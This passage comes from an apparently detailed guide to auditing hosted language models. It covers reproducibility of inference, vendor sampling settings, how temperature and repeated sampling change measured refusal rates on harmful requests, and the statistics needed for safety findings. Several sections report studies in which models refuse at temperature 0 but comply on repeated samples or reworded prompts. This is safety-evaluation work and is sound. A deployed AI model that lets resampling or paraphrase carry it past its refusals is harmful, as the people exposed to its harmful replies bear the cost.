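Fu and colleagues suggest that testers may be able to estimate this risk from the token probabilities of a single run, instead of repeating it many times. They haven't tested the method. It would work only for models whose API returns log-probabilities, and an auditor would have to check separately whether near-ties between tokens change anything that affects the grade.

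### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Engineers can remove this source of variation if they control the serving software. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the parts that add up lists of numbers so that they use the same order whatever the batch size, which it calls batch invariance. Normalisation (which keeps the numbers at a similar scale), matrix multiplication and attention all needed the change.

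Attention, the operation through which a model uses the text so far, was the hardest to make reproducible. The number of terms it adds up grows with every token. Ordinary software chooses how many groups to split them into based on how many cores are free, so it might divide 1,000 earlier positions into four groups of 250 one time and five groups of 200 the next. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the groups instead of their number. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 positions are always split into three full groups and one of 232, however many cores are free.

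With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds, or about 60% longer than the standard software, after an improvement to attention. Thinking Machines Lab hadn't put much effort into speed, so a well-engineered version would probably be faster.

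Twelve days later, LMSYS, which publishes open-source software for running models, announced a deterministic mode for its server program SGLang in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The mode built directly on Thinking Machines Lab's work.

Another approach is to keep more digits. A computer with six significant digits would get 1008 from adding 1000, 4 and 4 in any order. Many models run on 16-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed using 32-bit numbers, which gave more stable results. Storing the weights this way doubles the memory they need, as Fu and colleagues note in their summary of that work. Yuan and colleagues also tried using 32 bits only for the arithmetic, which avoids storing larger weights but still makes the calculations more complex. Extra digits make the errors smaller, so fewer near-ties flip, but the order of addition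 can still vary.

An auditor who downloads an open model can use these methods and publish text that others should be able to reproduce exactly, though they may need the same type of GPU and the same software versions, because both can also change the results. Customers of a hosted model can't choose how the provider's servers perform the calculations, and a provider that offered batch invariance would have to accept slower or more expensive service.

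### OpenAI's seed and fingerprint

In November 2023, OpenAI tried to give customers some control over whether identical requests returned the same answer by introducing a seed setting, initially for two models (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023). It also added a system fingerprint to each reply, a short code that identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration used. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched, customers could expect outputs to be "mostly" identical. OpenAI said it might update its infrastructure a few times a year, which would change the fingerprint.

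OpenAI's own demonstration shows how weak that promise was. The company asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with seed 123 and a temperature of 0. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but only two were identical. One reply differed from the rest in the headline. The other four shared their first two sentences and split in the third. They differed in whether "scientists and engineers" or NASA would continue to push the boundaries of space travel, and in whether they stopped there.

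OpenAI concluded that the seed had made the results much more consistent than those of an earlier batch of five, but the lower temperature probably explains the improvement. The earlier batch used no seed and a temperature of 0.7, while the later one used a temperature of 0, at which there are no random draws for a seed to fix.

OpenAI wrote that the fingerprint changes whenever the customer changes the settings, yet the two batches in its demonstration used different settings and returned the same fingerprint. An auditor therefore could not treat a matching fingerprint as proof of matching settings. The fingerprint would have been more useful as a warning, since a new one suggested that something on OpenAI's side had changed.

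OpenAI has since marked the guide as archived. In a discussion on its developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users report that the newer Responses API has no seed setting and that the older Chat Completions API lists it as deprecated. Another setting, top_p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to p. One user recommends setting it to a millionth, so that only the most probable token can be drawn. Like temperature 0, this removes the random draws, but rounding can still change which token is the most probable.

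Google also promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when a customer reuses a seed, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. Changing the temperature or another setting may change the response even if the seed stays the same.

### The settings Anthropic has withdrawn

Anthropic went further and removed most of its customers' control over sampling. Its API used to accept temperature, top_p and top_k, which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens. In the example of Australia's capital, a top_p of 0.9 or a top_k of 1 would leave only "Canberra". Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and, for 2025, its *Release Notes* list the changes below.

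| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The default top_p falls from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 accepts temperature or top_p, but not both together |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a request sets any of the three to a non-default value |
| May and June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 follow the same rule |
| August 2026 | Anthropic removes all three settings from its Python library |
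| October 2026 | On Claude Haiku 5.5, any of the three can cause an error |

The current flagship has the same restrictions, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out all three settings. According to Anthropic's reference page for its Ruby library, which gives the most exact account, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature except 1.0, any top_p below 0.99, and any top_k. They still accept a temperature of 1.0 so that older programs keep working. Anthropic adds that even a temperature of 0 never made results fully deterministic.

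Auditors can't test Claude Opus 4.7 at temperature 0, which many older tests used. A script that sets the temperature to 0 works on Opus 4.6 but fails on Opus 4.7. If an auditor deletes the setting so the script will run, she tests Opus 4.7 at the default temperature of 1.0. Any difference in failure rate between the two models could then come from the model or the temperature. To find out which, she would have to rerun Opus 4.6 at 1.0 while Anthropic still offers it.

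The May 2025 change to the default top_p is easier to miss because it caused no errors. An auditor who had never set top_p could send the same request before and after the change, but the API went from excluding roughly the least likely 0.1% of the probability at each token to excluding roughly the least likely 1%. This could matter a great deal to someone looking for rare failures, since some may begin with an unlikely token. Anthropic announced the change, and customers who knew about it could undo it by setting top_p to 0.999.

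In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it watermarks text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hidden pattern that marks it as AI-generated. The company warned that text from Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark when a request uses non-default sampling settings. The watermark may therefore depend on how the software draws tokens. Outside auditors can't tell whether adding the watermark changed the models' answers, but they can record the date.

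Customers of the newest Claude models can still set effort, which controls how much the model reasons. Setting it doesn't make replies repeatable, but leaving it unset makes models harder to compare because their defaults differ. The default is high on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 and medium on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that customers can't turn reasoning off on that model, and the same is true of Fable 5.2. Any reply from these two models can therefore include hidden reasoning text, in which two runs may diverge.

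### Settings that have no effect

Some interfaces accept a setting and ignore it, so the auditor gets no error message to show that it didn't work. OpenRouter does this with temperature on both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The same request to Opus 4.7 with temperature 0 returns an error when sent directly to Anthropic and a normal reply when sent through OpenRouter.

Defaults can also come from an intermediary that passes requests to the provider. OpenRouter's *Parameters* explains that the service fills in some missing settings with its own values, such as a temperature of 1.0. An auditor who sends a request through OpenRouter without setting a temperature may therefore not be testing the provider's default.

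Sometimes a setting that had no effect starts to work. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its own settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models. It now passes the value on to Anthropic. A tester who used this setting to request low effort in May and repeated the test in July would have sent identical requests, but only the July run would have used low effort. If the results differed, the tester would probably suspect that Anthropic had changed the model.

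The auditor's own software can cause the same problem. TanStack, which publishes tools for web developers, moved the temperature setting in its AI library. TanStack warns in *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* that a temperature set in the old place has no effect when the program runs. Its example of the new layout sets a temperature of 0.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but an auditor would still need to check whether that model uses the setting.

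Anthropic's API also changes some requests without returning an error. Since June 2026, requests for fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6 have run at standard speed, and a field in the reply shows the speed used. An auditor who stores only the text of each reply would lose that information.

Replaying a stored conversation with Claude Fable 5.2 from a different account can also change the answer. To continue a conversation, the customer's program sends back the earlier turns, including blocks that carry the model's reasoning. These blocks work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If a second auditor replays the conversation from her own, unlinked account, the API removes the blocks before the model receives them, without returning an error. The model then receives less information, even though she sent exactly what the first auditor sent. On the Claude API, an optional beta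 feature lists the removed blocks, so both auditors should turn it on.

Models from the same provider can accept different sampling settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts some that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects, so an auditor of GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 shouldn't rely on what an earlier model in the family accepted. She can test whether temperature has an effect by sending a question with many natural answers, such as "Name a city", 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at temperature 1. If the replies vary about as much in both sets, the setting probably has no effect. But if all 100 replies are "Paris", the test is inconclusive and she needs a different question.

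### What an auditor can promise

An auditor of a hosted frontier model can seldom promise that someone else will get identical text from the same request. But she can store every reply in full, with the exact request, the time, the route the request took and everything else the API returned, so that others can check what the model wrote on that occasion.

An auditor who reruns the 300 requests about drug doses will probably get many responses that differ from the originals, even if the provider has changed nothing, so she should compare failure rates instead of wording. The temperature may affect the failure rate as well as the wording, so both she and the original auditor need to know which value the model actually used.

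## How temperature changes a measured failure rate

Temperature takes effect when the serving software turns the scores of the candidate tokens, called logits, into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which favours the leading token, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead.

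Suppose a model receives a harmful request and its first token decides whether it refuses or complies. If only two tokens are possible, one for each choice, and the refusal token's logit is 2 higher, the chance of complying at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(2/T)).

| Temperature | Chance of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 26.9% |

An auditor who tests this request at temperature 0 will record a refusal every time, while about one in eight users at temperature 1 will get the harmful reply. The gap can be wider when a model has several ways to comply. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.4 and three openings that lead to compliance have 0.2 each, the model complies in 60% of replies at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0.

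A test at temperature 0 can also overstate how often a model fails. If complying leads refusing by 2 logits on an item, the model fails every time at temperature 0 but only 88% of the time at temperature 1. The effect on the overall failure rate therefore depends on the mix of items. If refusing leads by 2 logits on 95 of 100 items and complying leads by 2 on the other five, the failure rate is 5% at temperature 0 and about 16% at temperature 1. If the items were split evenly, it would be 50% at both.

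Assuming that one token decides whether a model refuses is a simplification, but refusals do tend to start the same way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen2.5 7B gave 91 refusals to one set of harmful requests at temperature 0, and 87 of them began "I'm sorry, but I".

Other sampling settings can cancel the effect of temperature. In the two-option example, refusing has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1. With top_p at 0.8, refusing reaches the limit by itself, so the software discards complying and the failure disappears. At temperature 2, refusing has a probability of only 0.73, so complying can still be sampled, assuming the software applies temperature before top_p. In practice, the effect of top_p may be small. *SafeChain* (2025) found that top_p and top_k made no significant difference to the safety of reasoning models, although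 temperature did.

### Requests that a model refuses only some of the time

Howard and colleagues took the requests that seven open models refused at temperature 0 and sampled ten replies to each request at each higher temperature. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of these requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. At temperature 2, 14.5% to 38% did. The number of replies per request was the same, so the increase came from the temperature. Some of these replies weren't failures, because the models had also refused some harmless requests.

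Most of a model's refusals can prove unreliable when testers repeat each request many more times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply at temperature 0 | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
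|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counted toward Llama 3.1 8B's 74% if even one of 10,000 replies was harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that the model usually complies. The comparison also changes both the temperature and the number of tries, so it can't show how much each contributed. An automated grader scored the replies, and a grader that wrongly flagged an average of one safe reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as harmful even if every reply were safe. But the same grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3, so grading errors could explain the higher figures only if they were much more common for some models than for others.

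Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Over all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model. The next table gives the share that got more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature.

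| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so the changes in the first row come from rounding in the model's arithmetic and from the grader. Qwen 2.5's verdict changed on 81 requests at temperature 0. For at least nine of these requests, all five replies were identical and only the grader's label differed.

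More than half of the requests with changing labels moved only between refusal and partial compliance. If the grader had counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of changing requests over the 20 runs would have fallen from 24.9% to 11.4%. Stability also varied by subject. In a separate analysis of Llama, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that measure, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. This fits the formula, since temperature affects a verdict most when the options are close in probability.

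Hosted commercial models also sometimes refuse a request on one try and not on another. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) collected about 4,500 refusals of harmless or controversial requests in August 2026 from six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan sent each request four more times with the provider's default sampling settings. In at least 399 cases, about 9%, the model refused some of the four and not others. The real share may be higher, because Jordan counted a reply only when two grader models agreed on it.

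Requesting temperature 0 didn't make GPT-5.1 Chat consistent, though the API may have ignored the setting. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, the model refused to rate a pseudo-scientific claim in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026, and gave a score in the others. Some models are more consistent than others. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each image-editing request five times. GPT refused some requests on one run and carried them out on another, while Gemini refused less often and more consistently.

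When verdicts are mixed, the auditor also has to decide what counts as a refusal. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was asked to fill in a sensitive survey as 627 invented people, with three seeds for each. It refused at least once for 17.1% of them, but all three times for only 2.7%. An auditor could report either figure as the refusal rate.

### Changing verdicts and average rates

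The average failure rate can stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) drew 100 replies per prompt from a small open model, Gemma 3N E4B, at each of three temperatures, and found a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In Larsen's tests, the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, although verdicts changed more often there. Larsen suggests that some of the replies at temperature 1 were too incoherent to help anyone.

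Results from other studies vary with the model and the subject of the test. *SafeChain* reports that a safety score for the reasoning model R1-7B fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found more harmful output at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0 in models based on Llama, but no visible difference in those based on Mistral.

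Outside safety testing, the effect of temperature can be negligible. *GYROval* (2026) tested the cultural values of eleven models and found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended temperatures. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked four open models 1,094 knowledge questions, and moving from temperature 0 to 1 changed their recall scores by less than one percentage point. A higher temperature may make some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, as in the evenly split example. But on a safety test where the model refuses nearly everything at temperature 0, most of the changes can only add failures.

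### When only the wording changes

Many measurements of variability compare the text of replies but not the verdicts on them. For *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent everyday prompts, such as a request for gardening advice, 20 or 30 times each to GPT-4o mini through its API and to a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the number of different texts divided by the number of runs, averaged over the prompts.

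| Model | Temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With 30 runs, a score of 0.24 means about seven different texts. Even perfectly repeatable output would score 0.03, or 0.05 with 20 runs, because there is always at least one text. The score isn't the chance that a second call returns something new, although Nicholson reads it roughly that way. If 24 of 30 replies were identical and the other six all differed, the score would be 0.23, but 37% of pairs of replies would differ.

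At temperature 0, rewording the prompt more than doubled the number of different replies for both models. At 0.7, almost every reply was different even when the prompt stayed the same. But an auditor can't infer failure rates from these figures, because Nicholson compared only the wording of the replies and left out any run in which the model refused.

A reply's wording can change a lot between runs without changing the verdict. When *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a refusal test at temperature 0, 12% to 58% of replies matched word for word. The verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

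Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish between reproducing the exact text, the same range of outcomes at the same frequencies, and the same meaning. To reproduce a failure rate, testers need to get the same frequencies. Joshi and colleagues argue that looking only at the most probable reply hides rare failures, and the results from Angell and colleagues support this.

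### Choosing a temperature for an audit

The right temperature depends on what the auditor wants to claim. To make a claim about what users experience, she should test at the temperature their requests use. Requests that don't set a temperature use the provider's default, which is why Jordan chose it. If a hospital's chatbot sets the temperature to 0, she should test at 0, because a test at 1 would measure replies that patients never see.

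To support a claim about worst cases, an auditor should test a range of temperatures that customers can select and collect many replies at each. The highest temperature isn't necessarily the most dangerous, because the text can become garbled. When Howard and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with its default truncation setting, an automated check flagged 70.5% of replies as garbled at temperature 1.5 and nearly all at temperature 2. A grader might score garbled text as safe, so the auditor should count it separately.

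She should also vary the wording of her items, which can matter more than the temperature. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

An auditor comparing results should keep the temperature fixed. Verdicts vary less at temperature 0. In Larsen's tests of Llama, a single reply at temperature 0 agreed with the majority of five replies at that temperature for 98.7% of requests, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Checking whether an endpoint has changed since last month therefore takes fewer replies per request at temperature 0, but the result is not a better estimate of the model's behavior at temperature 1.

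Two models set to the same temperature may not have the same amount of randomness. A model in which refusing leads by 4 logits complies 1.8% of the time at temperature 1, while one in which refusing leads by only 2 logits complies at that rate at temperature 0.5. A buyer choosing between the two may learn more from a test of each model at its default temperature, provided the auditor presents the result as a comparison of the endpoints as sold.

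### When the API fixes the temperature

Recent Claude models accept only a temperature of 1.0. An auditor can still measure what their users experience, since every other customer of the endpoint is limited to the same value. She can also look for rare failures by sending each item more times.

She can't use the majority verdict to infer what the model would do at temperature 0. In the example with three ways to comply, most replies at temperature 1 comply, but the model refuses at temperature 0. If the API returns log-probabilities, she can divide those for the first token by another temperature, convert them to probabilities and rescale these to add up to 1. She can then estimate how often the model would begin with a refusal at that temperature, but not what it would say later in the reply.

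Testers can still compare the model with others at temperature 1.0, if the other models accept that setting. Testing models at different temperatures makes their differences hard to interpret. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) set the temperature to 0 wherever it could and used the default on APIs without the setting. It described those defaults as deterministic or low in randomness, which would not be true of a default of 1.0.

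An auditor can also run her items on an open model at several temperatures. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, recommend including an open model as a baseline and reporting the configuration of every model tested. If the open model's failure rate rises from 2% at temperature 0 to 10% at temperature 1, the auditor knows that her items can be sensitive to temperature and that she shouldn't compare a new result at 1 with an old one at 0. She still doesn't know how large the difference would be for Claude.

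## How many test items and repeats a finding needs

Suppose an auditor sends 200 items to a model once each, and 10% of the replies fail. Rerunning the same items will probably give a slightly different rate, and using 200 new items may give one that differs more. To work out how uncertain her finding is, she first has to decide whether it is about those 200 items or about all the questions they represent.

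Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions of a similar kind. They evaluated 22 models through APIs on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model is then reliably better on the benchmark's questions but might not be better on similar ones.

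*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving test with public questions as an example of a case where only the fixed set of questions matters. An audit against a regulator's published list of forbidden requests would be similar. By contrast, the general claim that a model gives unsafe drug doses is about the wider population of possible questions.

### Variation between items and within them

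Each item has its own probability of failure, p, which the auditor can only estimate from the replies. If she sends n items k times each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

B/n + W/(nk),

where B is the variance of p between items and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variation within an item from one reply to the next. For the fixed set only the second term counts, because the items stay the same. The square root of the variance is the standard error. In a large test, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time.

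Suppose that 150 of the 200 items never fail, 40 fail a quarter of the time and 10 always fail. The true rate is (40 × 0.25 + 10)/200, or 10%. B is 0.0525 and W is 0.0375, which gives these standard errors in percentage points.

| Repeats per item | Requests | For these 200 items | For the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 1.6 |

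Ten repeats of each item make the finding about the fixed set much more precise, but they barely improve the estimate for the wider population. If the auditor used the same 2,000 requests on 2,000 different items, the standard error for the population would be 0.7 points. New items therefore support a general claim better than repeats do, unless writing and checking them costs much more than sending them.

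The last column also assumes the auditor drew her items at random from the population. If she chose questions she expected to cause trouble, the real uncertainty about ordinary questions is larger by an amount the formula doesn't measure.

Treating the 2,000 responses from ten repeats as independent results is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 0.7 points, when the correct figure for the population is 1.7. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeats for each item, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of items. He also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation, because doing so can change the rate being measured.

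The opposite mistake is to use the population's standard error for a claim about the fixed set. With one repeat, this gives 2.1 points instead of 1.4. To avoid this, auditors need at least two repeats of some items, because they can't separate B from W with a single reply per item.

Two tests with the same average score can need different mixes of items and repeats. In an example from NIST's summary, models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question than on each argument question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Repeats would therefore improve precision more for the argument questions, while new items would improve it more for the table questions. Keller and colleagues estimate both kinds of variation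 with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. This model gives narrower intervals than simple averages but relies on more assumptions about the data.

### Failures that disappear when nothing has changed

One run of the 200 items produces about 20 failures. Ten come from the items that always fail, and about ten come from the 40 that fail a quarter of the time. In a rerun, the first ten will fail again, but only about a quarter of the other ten will. So about 12 or 13 of the original 20 failures recur, even though the model has not changed.

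A provider could rerun only the 20 published failures, find that seven or eight now pass, and announce that it had fixed more than a third of them. If it reran all 200 items, it would again find about 20 failures, because seven or eight items that passed the first time would now fail. A rerun therefore has to include the items that originally passed.

An item that fails a quarter of the time has about a 4% chance (0.75¹¹) of passing 11 times in a row, so the auditor needs 11 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. With three tries, about 17 of the 40 unreliable items would look safe, and 83% of all 200 items would show no failures. Similarly, in a real study, Broadwater sent each safety prompt to several models three times, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. A small number of combinations accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts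 failed all three times.

More repeats can also raise the reported failure rate if the auditor counts an item as failed when any of its replies fails. With ten repeats, about 48 of the 200 items (24%) would fail at least once, although only 10% of replies fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates are often meaningless, partly because one researcher may report the share of items that fail at least once and another the share of replies that fail.

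A report that mixes counts of prompts with counts of responses may leave readers unable to calculate the rate they need. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sent the model 328 harmful prompts five times each and reported four cases in which its response was worse than a fixed refusal. The four cases are prompts, so the rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. Readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't include the number of responses, out of 1,640, that were worse than the refusal.

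### Items that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the auditor chose each item independently. If she writes questions about 12 drugs and invents five patients for each, a model that is wrong about one drug may fail all five questions about that drug. Her 60 items therefore give less information than 60 unrelated questions would.

Miller's remedy is to use a clustered standard error, which adds a term for items in the same group that tend to pass or fail together. He calculated it for three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

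An auditor can estimate in advance how much precision grouping will lose. With m items per group and a correlation of ρ between items in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In the 12-drug example, with five items per drug and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 60 items give about as much precision as 20 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school mathematics problems that researchers had generated by changing the names and numbers in templates. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the grouping by template contained the true score only about half the time, instead of the intended 95%.

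Grouping matters less when the items within a group have little in common. In Qiu's programming tasks, drawn from 12 software projects, the project explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. But an auditor with very few groups can't measure the effect from her own data. Qiu tried resampling whole groups, a standard way to allow for clustering. With ten templates, the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time, and when all the programming tasks came from a single project, they never contained it. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation within groups from a pilot or from earlier results on the same kind of test. For a new audit, it is simpler to cover more drugs with fewer patients each.

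### Error bars for small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

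The problem is easiest to see when almost every reply passes. If one of 60 items fails, the usual interval runs from −1.6% to 4.9%, although a failure rate can't be negative. If none fails, the interval shrinks to exactly zero, as if the auditor were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where r is the measured rate and z is 1.96. For one failure in 60 it runs from 0.3% to 8.9%.

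For 20 failures in 200 items, the usual interval is 5.8% to 14.2% and Wilson's is 6.6% to 14.9%, so the choice of method makes little difference. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works with thousands of questions. Their objection matters most for audits like the pharmacist's, which may have a few dozen expensive items and hardly any failures.

The Wilson interval also assumes independent results, so an auditor can use it for one reply per item but not for pooled repeats or related items. In the simulations with small sets of grouped questions, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage.

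### When no response fails

If an endpoint fails with probability p and the auditor sends n independent queries, the chance that she sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 queries and a p of about 1%, that chance is 5%. So if none of the 300 queries fails, she can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n queries without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

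The same 300 queries are a poor test for rarer failures, as the next table shows.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 queries find a failure | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

At the rate in the middle row, a service that answers a million requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily, and an audit of 300 queries would probably miss them. Kaur compared eight widely used test sets with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for a rate of 0.1%. A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of the 520 prompts in one of these sets produces a harmful reply, that limit is 0.57%, and Kaur recommends publishing it instead of reporting only that nothing went wrong.

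This works only if the queries are independent. If the pharmacist had found no unsafe doses in 60 items sent five times each, the auditor couldn't claim a limit of 1%, because some items might fail every time and a set of 60 could easily miss them. The auditor would have to use n = 60, which gives a limit of 4.9% that holds however the failures are spread among the items. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one independent trial. To run another, a different expert would have to start from the beginning.

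### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller sample

Testing directly for very rare failures soon becomes unaffordable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) proposes a way to estimate them from fewer queries. The method estimates each test query's chance of producing a harmful reply, called its elicitation probability, and then forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

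The forecasting method converts each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small values. It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to a share of one in 90,000 gives a forecast of the highest score among 90,000 queries.

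Most of Jones and colleagues' experiments asked Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the worst of 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of sample sizes, starting at 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

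If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That might be precise enough to decide whether a problem needs more testing, but not to certify that a model is safe. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, so another sample from the same source could produce a different forecast.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating both sets the same way, and they didn't study what happens when the distribution changes. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would break the assumption, as would a new group of customers who ask different questions.

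An outside auditor may also struggle to measure the elicitation probabilities. Most of the experiments used log-probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which took a single pass through the model. If an API doesn't return suitable log-probabilities, the auditor has to sample many replies to each query. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 replies per query, and the forecasts were still accurate. A forecast from 1,000 queries, with 100 replies to each, would need 100,000 requests.

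### Reporting the worst of many results

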